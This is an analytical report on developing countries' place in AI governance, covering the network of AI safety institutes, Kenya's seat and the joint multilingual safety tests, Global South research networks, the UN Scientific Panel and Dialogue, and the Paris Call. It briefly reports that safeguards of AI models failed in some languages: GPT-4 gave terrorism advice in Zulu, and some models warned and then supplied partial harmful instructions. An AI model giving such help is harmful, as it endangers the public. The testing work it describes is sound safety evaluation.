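The network does not appear to have published admission rules. The closest thing is a phrase in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), in which leaders praised "public and/or government-backed institutions" that research or test AI safety or write guidance on it. Members take part through such an institution, which can contribute to a test only if it has staff who can write or translate the questions, run a model and judge the answers. Most developing countries have no public office that does this work, so they would have no staff to send.

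Kenya's membership shows that a country can join the network without a dedicated safety institute, despite the network's original name. Kenya still had none ten months after it joined, according to Segun and colleagues. The network's publications refer to "government mandated offices" as well as institutes, and Kenya presumably takes part through such an office.

India's government announced a safety institute in January 2025, but 18 months later the country was still not a member of the network. The institute is organised as a hub, rather than a single laboratory, and shares work among universities and other partners. This suits a country where, as Abhishek Singh of the IndiaAI Mission put it, limited expertise exists in some institutions. It is unclear whether India applied to join the network or preferred to stay outside a group whose agenda others had set.

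An institute is therefore neither strictly necessary nor sufficient for membership. A country must want to join, and the existing members must want to admit it. Lack of staff is probably the main barrier for a state such as Malawi, while politics presumably matters more for India or Brazil.

Before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues warned that if the summits were built around the network, China and other states outside it could feel excluded and lose interest in the summits as well. They suggested finding ways for non-members to work with the network, but the British accounts of its meetings in December 2025 and July 2026 do not mention any such ways.

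### What Kenya's seat meant for tests in Swahili

Network members have published three joint tests of AI models, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently* (2026), a study of who controls AI evaluation. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot in November 2024, and further tests followed in February and July 2025. The study records separately who designed each test and who ran the models, which is useful because a country can take part without doing either.

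Kenya took part in the second exercise, which tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. Wiaterek and colleagues report such a failure, in which GPT-4 gave advice on committing terrorism to people who wrote to it in Zulu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes tested two models in ten languages, including Swahili.

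The work had four main steps:

- The institutes translated about 700 English prompts into nine languages, or checked machine translations of them. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules.
- Singapore's institute put the prompts to both models in every language.
- Another AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal.
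- People who knew the language checked those judgements, and Singapore's institute analysed the results with comments from the others.

The safeguards were slightly weaker in most other languages than in English, though usually within 10% to 15% of the English result. In Swahili, as in Malay and Telugu, the models sometimes began with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway. The models also produced more invented or meaningless text in Swahili, Telugu and Farsi than in languages with more training data.

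Kenya's membership probably explains why Swahili was included, since the institutes chose languages for which they had fluent speakers. This benefits the tens of millions of people who speak it. A language can also be tested without its country being a member. India is not a member, but the institutes covered Telugu, which is spoken mainly in southern India, and added Hindi in the third exercise, on AI agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* has separate sections on Hindi, Telugu and Swahili, and lists Kenya among the participants.

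There is much less evidence that Kenya influenced the design. Vij and colleagues write that Singapore led the multilingual exercise, while *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, credits Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom. Neither account names Kenya as a leader. The prompts came from three existing collections, by the industry-backed group MLCommons, the American company Meta and a Japanese research institute. Some referred to Japanese media figures whom most Kenyans would not know.

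The institutes themselves recognised this problem and concluded that testers should adapt prompts to each culture, not just translate them literally. Their discussions also led to a new category for answers that were neither "acceptable" nor "unacceptable". Kenyan reviewers may have contributed to these changes, but the account of the exercise does not record who proposed them.

Australia and Japan not only translated and checked the tests but also ran them, in Mandarin and Japanese. Kenya could do the same in Swahili fairly cheaply, because one of the two models, Google's Gemma 2, is small enough to run on a single high-end chip. Kenya would find it harder to pay and keep the engineers than to buy the chip.

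Anyone can download the two models used in this exercise, so membership did not give Kenya access to restricted models. Singapore's institute also published the prompts and the testing software, which means officials in Bangladesh could repeat the exercise in Bengali without joining the network. But from outside the network, they could not help decide which harms to test and what counts as a safe answer, and other evaluators are likely to copy those decisions.

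The network began turning those decisions into guidance in July 2026, when it completed its first guide to good practice for independent evaluators. The guide covers how to choose a benchmark, make results comparable and find out what a model can really do. The Singaporean, Canadian and French institutes also published papers on open questions. The French institute's paper covers what to test first when money and staff are short, a question that matters at least as much in Kenya as in France.

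Kenya's seat has brought the country's main national language into two international tests, but there is no public evidence that Kenya has changed the network's methods or priorities. Kenya has been a member for only two years and may gain influence later if it develops its own testing team.

### Proposals for a regional African body

Countries short of staff could share an institute, such as the African one that Segun and colleagues want. Wiaterek and colleagues propose a faster route, a safety group at the Africa AI Council that would start with existing experts. A permanent task force would then check whether the models used in Africa meet African safety standards.

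They argue for a regional task force mostly because plans for building national AI governance often span one or two years or more, and models improve much faster than that. The task force could start from existing groups, such as the ILINA Program or the Wits MIND Institute in South Africa. As countries developed their own testing offices, it would become a place for them to compare results.

Wiaterek and colleagues call Africa's exclusion from the safety network a "critical gap", because members may learn about risks that nobody will tell outsiders about. The exclusion was not complete, since Kenya had joined six months before they wrote this. But Kenya has no mandate to pass information to other African governments, and it could not test models in all of the continent's more than 2,000 languages.

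A regional body could ask to join the network on the same terms as the EU, which is a member alongside France. The African Union would be the obvious applicant, but it would first have to decide which institution would host the testers, who would pay them and whether member states must act on the testers' findings. The Council has no safety group yet, so none of this seems close.

### The Global South network launched in New Delhi

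Researchers have moved faster than governments. On 20 February 2026, five organisations launched their own network at the New Delhi summit. The founders were Digital Futures Lab, the Global Center on AI Governance, the International Innovation Corps, the Brazilian institute ITS Rio, and a centre at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras. They presented it as the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, although the session's title used the name Global South AI Safety Research Network.

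Urvashi Aneja, founder of Digital Futures Lab, said many countries in the Global South were unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). She argued that civil society groups could fill some of the gap because they see how people use AI in clinics, courts and schools, where many problems arise that laboratory tests miss. As an example, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation said that in some African languages the phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking translates literally as "thrown away water", so an AI system could miss an emergency.

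Thigo welcomed the network as "timely but also late". He said the way discussions on safety were organised had shut developing countries out, and that Kenya was the only Global South member of the international network of institutes. The claim about Kenya is correct if Singapore counts as part of the North. Thigo had spoken of benefits for all nations in San Francisco fifteen months earlier, and no other developing country had joined the international network since then.

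His complaint fits the record. By the time of the launch, the institutes had completed three joint tests and Bengio's team had published two editions of the safety report. A new group can still add languages and problems that this earlier work missed, but it has to work with definitions and methods that are becoming standard.

The network planned five projects for its first year:

- benchmarks for AI in several languages
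- a classification of gender-related harms, to support a database of incidents
- guidelines for governments that buy AI
- better methods of evaluation, including work on how AI affects jobs
- tests of whether AI tools meet the needs of doctors and other health workers

It is a network of research groups, so joining it does not give a government a seat among the institutes. It also cannot make a company hand over a model. Natasha Crampton of Microsoft raised the practical difficulty of extending careful work with local communities to thousands of languages and continuing to pay for it. The Masakhane African Language Hub, whose director also spoke at the launch, works on about 50 languages.

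Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras worried about duplication because groups in Africa, in China and around the UN were starting similar networks. He wanted them to coordinate and focus on problems that need work across borders. He is well placed to help, since he is India's nominee on the safety report panel and his centre is one of the new network's founders. His two roles give the network an informal route to Bengio's writers, but that route depends on him alone.

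The guidelines for buyers may be the most useful of the five projects for a government with no seat on the panel or in the network. Amir Banifatemi of the technology company Cognizant said at the launch that companies face "no penalty" for being unsafe. A health ministry can impose one by refusing to buy a system until the seller shows that it works safely in the local language. The ministry would still need someone to check the seller's evidence, but finding one trained official is easier than staffing an institute.

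## Why many developing countries prefer the United Nations

Many developing countries want governments to settle AI questions mainly at the United Nations. Lula argued for this in New Delhi, and the BRICS leaders gave the UN the central role in their July 2025 declaration on AI, issued under Brazil's chairmanship. The Group of 77 and China, the largest negotiating bloc of developing countries, takes a similar position. In February 2026, Uruguay's delegate, speaking for the bloc, reminded the General Assembly of the group's demand for international frameworks that give developing countries a fair part in governing AI, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026).

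### Votes, blocs and a development mandate

Every UN member has a seat and one vote in the General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution that a powerful state opposes. Barbados has never signed an AI summit text, but its vote in the Assembly counts as much as the United States' vote. This equality does not extend to the Security Council, where the five permanent members, none of them African or Latin American, hold vetoes.

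A vote is of limited use to a delegation that has no time to read the draft. The Group of 77, which has well over 100 members, eases this problem by negotiating as a bloc, so a ministry with one AI official can leave much of the bargaining to the group's negotiators. African governments had no such help in New Delhi, where each had to examine and approve the declaration alone. But members as different as India, the Gulf states and the world's poorest countries must first agree among themselves, which is easier on a general subject such as capacity building than on how to test a frontier model.

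African governments also meet at the UN as the African Group, one of the five regional groups that share out seats on UN bodies. They can present a joint position on AI through this existing group, but the African Union was still working on that position in April 2026.

The UN also has a permanent mandate on development, so capacity building stays on its agenda, whereas each summit host can decide how much priority to give it. The UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity*, published in September 2024, lists subjects that matter to some regions but get little attention in the main AI initiatives outside the UN. These subjects include access to computing power, control of training data and the use of AI in armed conflict.

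### The 118 countries outside the main initiatives

Supporters of the UN often cite a finding by the Advisory Body, a group of experts that Guterres set up in October 2023. The body looked at seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries took part in all of them, while 118 of the UN's 193 members, mostly in the Global South, took part in none.

The seven initiatives were those of the OECD, the G20, the G7, the Global Partnership on AI and the Council of Europe, plus the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits. The Advisory Body generally counted a country as taking part if its government had endorsed the relevant text, and membership of the EU or the African Union alone did not count.

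The choice of initiatives affects the result. The G7 has seven member countries, so at most seven could have taken part in every initiative, however open the others were. The sample also leaves out agreements within a single region, so most of the 20 governments behind the Santiago Declaration were not credited for it. It also omits UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and the General Assembly's own resolutions. The finding therefore shows that most developing countries were outside the main groups led by rich states, not that they had never discussed AI internationally.

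The list of 118 countries that belonged to none of the seven initiatives must have shrunk since 2024. Ninety countries have signed the New Delhi declaration, and six more UN members signed in Paris but not in New Delhi. Fewer than 100 UN members have therefore never endorsed an AI summit text, and some of those, such as Argentina, belong to another of the seven initiatives. But a signature alone would be enough to take a country off the list. Bhutan would come off for signing in New Delhi, although it had no known part in writing the declaration.

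The Advisory Body accepts that small groups make sense while governments are still experimenting. It argues that these groups later undermine their own aims, because an agreed limit on dangerous AI can be enforced only if countries everywhere support it. This argument is convincing for misuse, since a criminal can run a downloaded model from any country, but less so for the training of frontier models, which only companies in a few countries can afford.

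### From two resolutions to a permanent forum

The General Assembly passed its first two resolutions on AI in 2024, one led by the United States and the other by China, the leading AI powers. The US-led resolution 78/265, adopted unanimously in March, concerns safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development and encourages countries to help developing states gain access to the technology. The China-led resolution 78/311, adopted in July, deals with international cooperation on capacity building.

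The Advisory Body took the two resolutions as a sign that the leading AI nations recognised the gaps in representation. Those nations were also competing for support. In December 2024 China and Zambia launched a Group of Friends at the UN, an informal circle of countries that promotes cooperation on AI capacity building. This gave China, with an African partner, a regular audience of developing countries in New York.

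In September 2024 governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a broad agreement on digital policy in which they promised to create a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI. They took another 11 months to agree how the two bodies would work, and set out the terms in resolution 79/325 in August 2025. The Compact also led to the Secretary-General's report proposing a Global Fund for AI.

Costa Rica and Spain led the talks on that resolution, and El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first Dialogue. By contrast, no Latin American government has hosted or co-chaired an AI summit, and El Salvador has never signed a summit text.

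The resolution covers only non-military AI, and it allows the Panel to assess evidence but not to tell governments what to do. The Advisory Body had recommended holding a dialogue twice a year, with one meeting focused more on opportunities and the other on risks. Governments agreed to only one a year, first in Geneva and then in New York in 2027.

### The Scientific Panel

The General Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members on 12 February 2026, four days before the New Delhi summit opened. The United States insisted on a recorded vote and called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and Ukraine said it supported the Panel but objected to the Russian expert.

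At the meeting, several developing countries said what they wanted from the Panel. China asked it to treat capacity building as a core issue and to reflect the experience of countries at different stages of development. Iran wanted the Panel to listen to developing countries and give them impartial scientific guidance. Mexico praised the geographic balance of the list and regretted that a vote had been called.

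A seat by right is still of little use to a government that cannot staff it or pay its dues. The result was lopsided, but only 121 of the 193 members voted or abstained. The EU and 15 other countries, most of them rich, welcomed the Panel in a joint statement, which suggests that most of the 72 members that did not take part were developing countries. Some delegates may have been in another meeting. A state can also lose its vote if it owes the UN two years of contributions, and the Assembly heard the same day that Ghana, Togo, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had paid enough to fall below that limit.

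The Panel is more varied than the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report. At least ten of its members come from the four regions: four from Africa (Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa and Uganda), two from Latin America and the Caribbean (Mexico, and Saint Kitts and Nevis), two from South Asia (India and Pakistan) and two from Southeast Asia (the Philippines and Singapore). IISD's *UN Secretary General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* lists most of these countries. Pakistan, Uganda, and Saint Kitts and Nevis have not signed any AI summit text and have no nominee on the safety report's panel.

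The experts serve in a personal capacity, so Uganda's government does not gain a vote on the findings. But the Panel's members are responsible for its assessments, whereas governments' nominees to the safety report only comment on other people's drafts. The South Centre reports that the Panel elected Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, and Yoshua Bengio as co-chairs at its first meeting, held online on 3 March. Bengio also chairs the safety report, which should help the two bodies avoid duplicating work but also gives the same Canadian scientist a leading role in both.

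Guterres said the Panel would let all member states engage "on an equal footing" regardless of their technological capacity, according to the Associated Press article *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Shared evidence can narrow the gap between well-staffed and poorly staffed ministries, but the latter still need people who can act on it.

Besides its required annual reports, the Panel publishes shorter papers. On 22 November 2026 it released a brief on capacity building, a subject that China and the Group of 77 had pressed for. The Panel found that AI models still perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. It recommended that countries test systems in their own languages, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The institutes'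 joint tests in Swahili had already revealed such problems, but the Panel can bring the findings to governments outside the institutes' network.

### The first Global Dialogue

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026, with participants from more than 170 countries. India used it to raise the Global South's capacity gaps. According to the South Centre, the agenda governments had agreed was much wider and included safe and secure AI, human rights, open-source software and making national rules compatible.

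Guterres's later statement that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI cannot be literally true. It would mean that only about 60 of the roughly 170 participants had done so, but 90 countries had already signed the New Delhi declaration, and 52 African states had signed their own in Kigali. He may have meant earlier talks of a particular kind. The turnout was still evidence of broad interest, since the Dialogue attracted far more countries than had signed any summit text.

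The Dialogue had a separate strand on safety. Two months later, Finlay (2026), who co-led that strand, warned in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* that AI risks were "at our front door" and said that a roadmap for dealing with them already existed. But the Dialogue is a forum for discussion and cannot require a company to follow a roadmap.

### Weaknesses of the UN route

General Assembly resolutions on AI are recommendations, so they are no more legally binding on governments than the summit declarations. The Advisory Body counted 29 documents from the UN and related organisations that deal specifically with AI in a particular field, none of them binding. Another 27 instruments were not written for AI but may apply to it, and 23 of those are binding. A poor country with a complaint about AI may therefore achieve more by invoking an existing treaty, such as one on human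 rights, than by invoking any of the new texts.

The UN is also slow. The Advisory Body recommended a dialogue, and the first meeting took place twenty-two months later. In that time France and India each organised a summit, and models improved so much that Anthropic judged one too dangerous for public release. Slowness matters most for frontier AI, because a finding about the most capable models can be out of date before 193 governments have discussed it.

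The UN is also hard for a small administration to use. Its work on AI is spread across dozens of agencies, and each tends to deal with a different ministry: UNESCO with education, the International Telecommunication Union with telecoms, and the International Labour Organization with labour. A large government can send a specialist to each agency, but in a small one the education ministry may support a text at UNESCO that the telecoms ministry has never seen. Negotiating as a bloc helps in the General Assembly, but it does not coordinate ministries at home.

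The UN's main weakness is that it has little power over the states and companies that build frontier models. The United States lost the vote on the Panel by a wide margin, but the result does not oblige it to give the Panel information or money. Days later, it signed the New Delhi declaration. American officials would apparently accept a global text on AI if it came from a summit and left companies free to act.

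### What summits can do better

The UN has not matched the summits in bringing companies and leading powers together. AI companies made voluntary commitments at the Seoul and New Delhi summits. Companies can attend the UN Dialogue, but the Assembly's resolutions are agreements among governments. At a summit, a minister from a developing country who wants computing credits or a data centre can meet the people who decide on them.

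Powerful states attend the summits, but this does not mean that developing countries can influence them there. Lula's speech in New Delhi, for example, had little effect on the declaration. A summit suits a government that has something to offer investors, as India does, but a government whose main leverage is its vote has more reason to prefer the General Assembly.

Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* argues against relying on a single venue, because when several efforts run in parallel, the others can compensate if one fails. The June ban on two Anthropic models, which neither the summits nor the UN prevented, shows why a government might want more than one way to reach the US government. But following several forums strains small ministries.

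The South Centre, which represents developing countries' interests, does not want to abandon the summits either. It argues that the New Delhi declaration set out the Global South's priorities and that the UN should now refine them and help carry them out. This division of labour is sensible because a permanent institution would keep working on the summits' promises after the host changes, although the UN would have only the money that governments chose to provide for them.

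### Countries that use both

India, Kenya and Brazil take part in both the summits and the UN process. India hosted a summit and spoke at the UN Dialogue, and an Indian professor sits on the UN Scientific Panel, according to UN India's *Indian professor among 40 experts on new UN AI panel*. Kenya has signed a joint statement at each of the four summits and belongs to the network of safety institutes. Its technology envoy, Philip Thigo, also served on the UN Advisory Body that produced the figure of 118 countries.

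Brazil has been the firmest of the three in its public support for the UN, but it has also tried other routes. In February Lula said that China's proposed AI organisation could not replace the universality of the UN. In July Brazil became one of the 29 founding members of that organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organisation, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Brazil can defend both positions, since joining an organisation does not mean wanting it to replace the UN.

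The new organisation, based in Shanghai, is a rival to the summits as well as to the UN. Its founders include ten African and 12 Asian countries. Cameroon, Pakistan and Venezuela, which are listed as founders in *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (China Economic Review, 2026), have signed no AI summit text. The article describes the organisation as a push to shape governance outside the UN system. However, by Ethiopia's account, reported in *Ethiopia Joins World AI Cooperation Organization as Founding Member* (Addamah, 2026), the body is independent but will follow the principles of the UN Charter. Guterres attended the signing, which made the body look less like a challenge to the UN.

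President Xi Jinping also promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, or about eight a year for each of 130 countries. The offer is small, but it has a number and a deadline, which most of the summits' passages on capacity building lack. Developing countries thus seem to prefer that the UN write the rules, but they will accept training or investment from whoever offers it.

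### The Paris Call and the Bridgetown summit

At a meeting hosted by Macron on 9 November 2026, six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026).

On 23 November Guterres and the prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, hosted a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. At the end of the summit, Guterres called on governments to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

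| | Paris Call | Guterres's proposed framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who can take part | Governments and companies that sign | All UN member states |
| Main content | Common evaluation of frontier models, shutdown mechanisms and incident reports | Common safety measures and testing, basic transparency and independent oversight |
| Companies | They sign and make commitments | Guterres wants them to be accountable, by means not yet agreed |
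| Developing countries | Evaluation methods that more regions can use | Support so that every country can apply the safeguards |
| Stage reached | A finished text that has gained signatories | A proposal for governments to negotiate |

The Paris Call began with no country from Africa, Latin America, South Asia or Southeast Asia. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) reported that the text is open to new signatories, and the list soon grew. The next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries. One was Sierra Leone, which had signed none of the summit declarations and was joining a text that others had already written. By the Bridgetown meeting, Macron put the total at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

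The text is nonetheless far more specific about frontier AI than anything the General Assembly has adopted. Developers promise to disclose what their models can do and what risks they know of, and to build in ways to shut them down, including during training. The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. A regulator in Freetown or Dhaka could use those results without belonging to the group, if the companies keep their promises.

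The Bridgetown summit suggests that developing countries care about safety as well as access. A small Caribbean state co-hosted the meeting on AI safety, where participants supported an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control and proposed shared regional pools of GPUs to give countries a basic level of computing power. Mottley argued that safety and inclusion are inseparable, since a country that cannot understand and regulate AI systems cannot protect its people, according to 谭's *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (2026). World Bank figures cited by the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, support her argument. High-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

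Guterres's framework would have little legal force. Gill said that "it's not a treaty, it's not regulation", but something countries could use to build their own safety systems. That makes agreement easier and suits states that lack such systems, but it could also change little for the makers of frontier models. The next day Guterres went further at the Security Council, calling for common baselines for frontier AI and for holding companies to account as governments do in aviation and medicine (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

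The deadline looks hard to meet. Governments took 11 months to agree on the terms of a panel and a discussion forum, which are much easier subjects than oversight of the world's most valuable companies. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to press for the plan. The United States sent a senior diplomat to Bridgetown, but it had opposed even the Panel nine months earlier.

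Mottley suggested a remedy that does not depend on a UN agreement. She wants a buyer to be able to cut off a model in an emergency, and said this "has to be a condition of the sale". Macron similarly said that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles to gain access to markets. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so a company could decline to sell there. A company would find it much harder to refuse the same condition from the whole Group of 77, but the group has not yet tried to bargain as a buyer.
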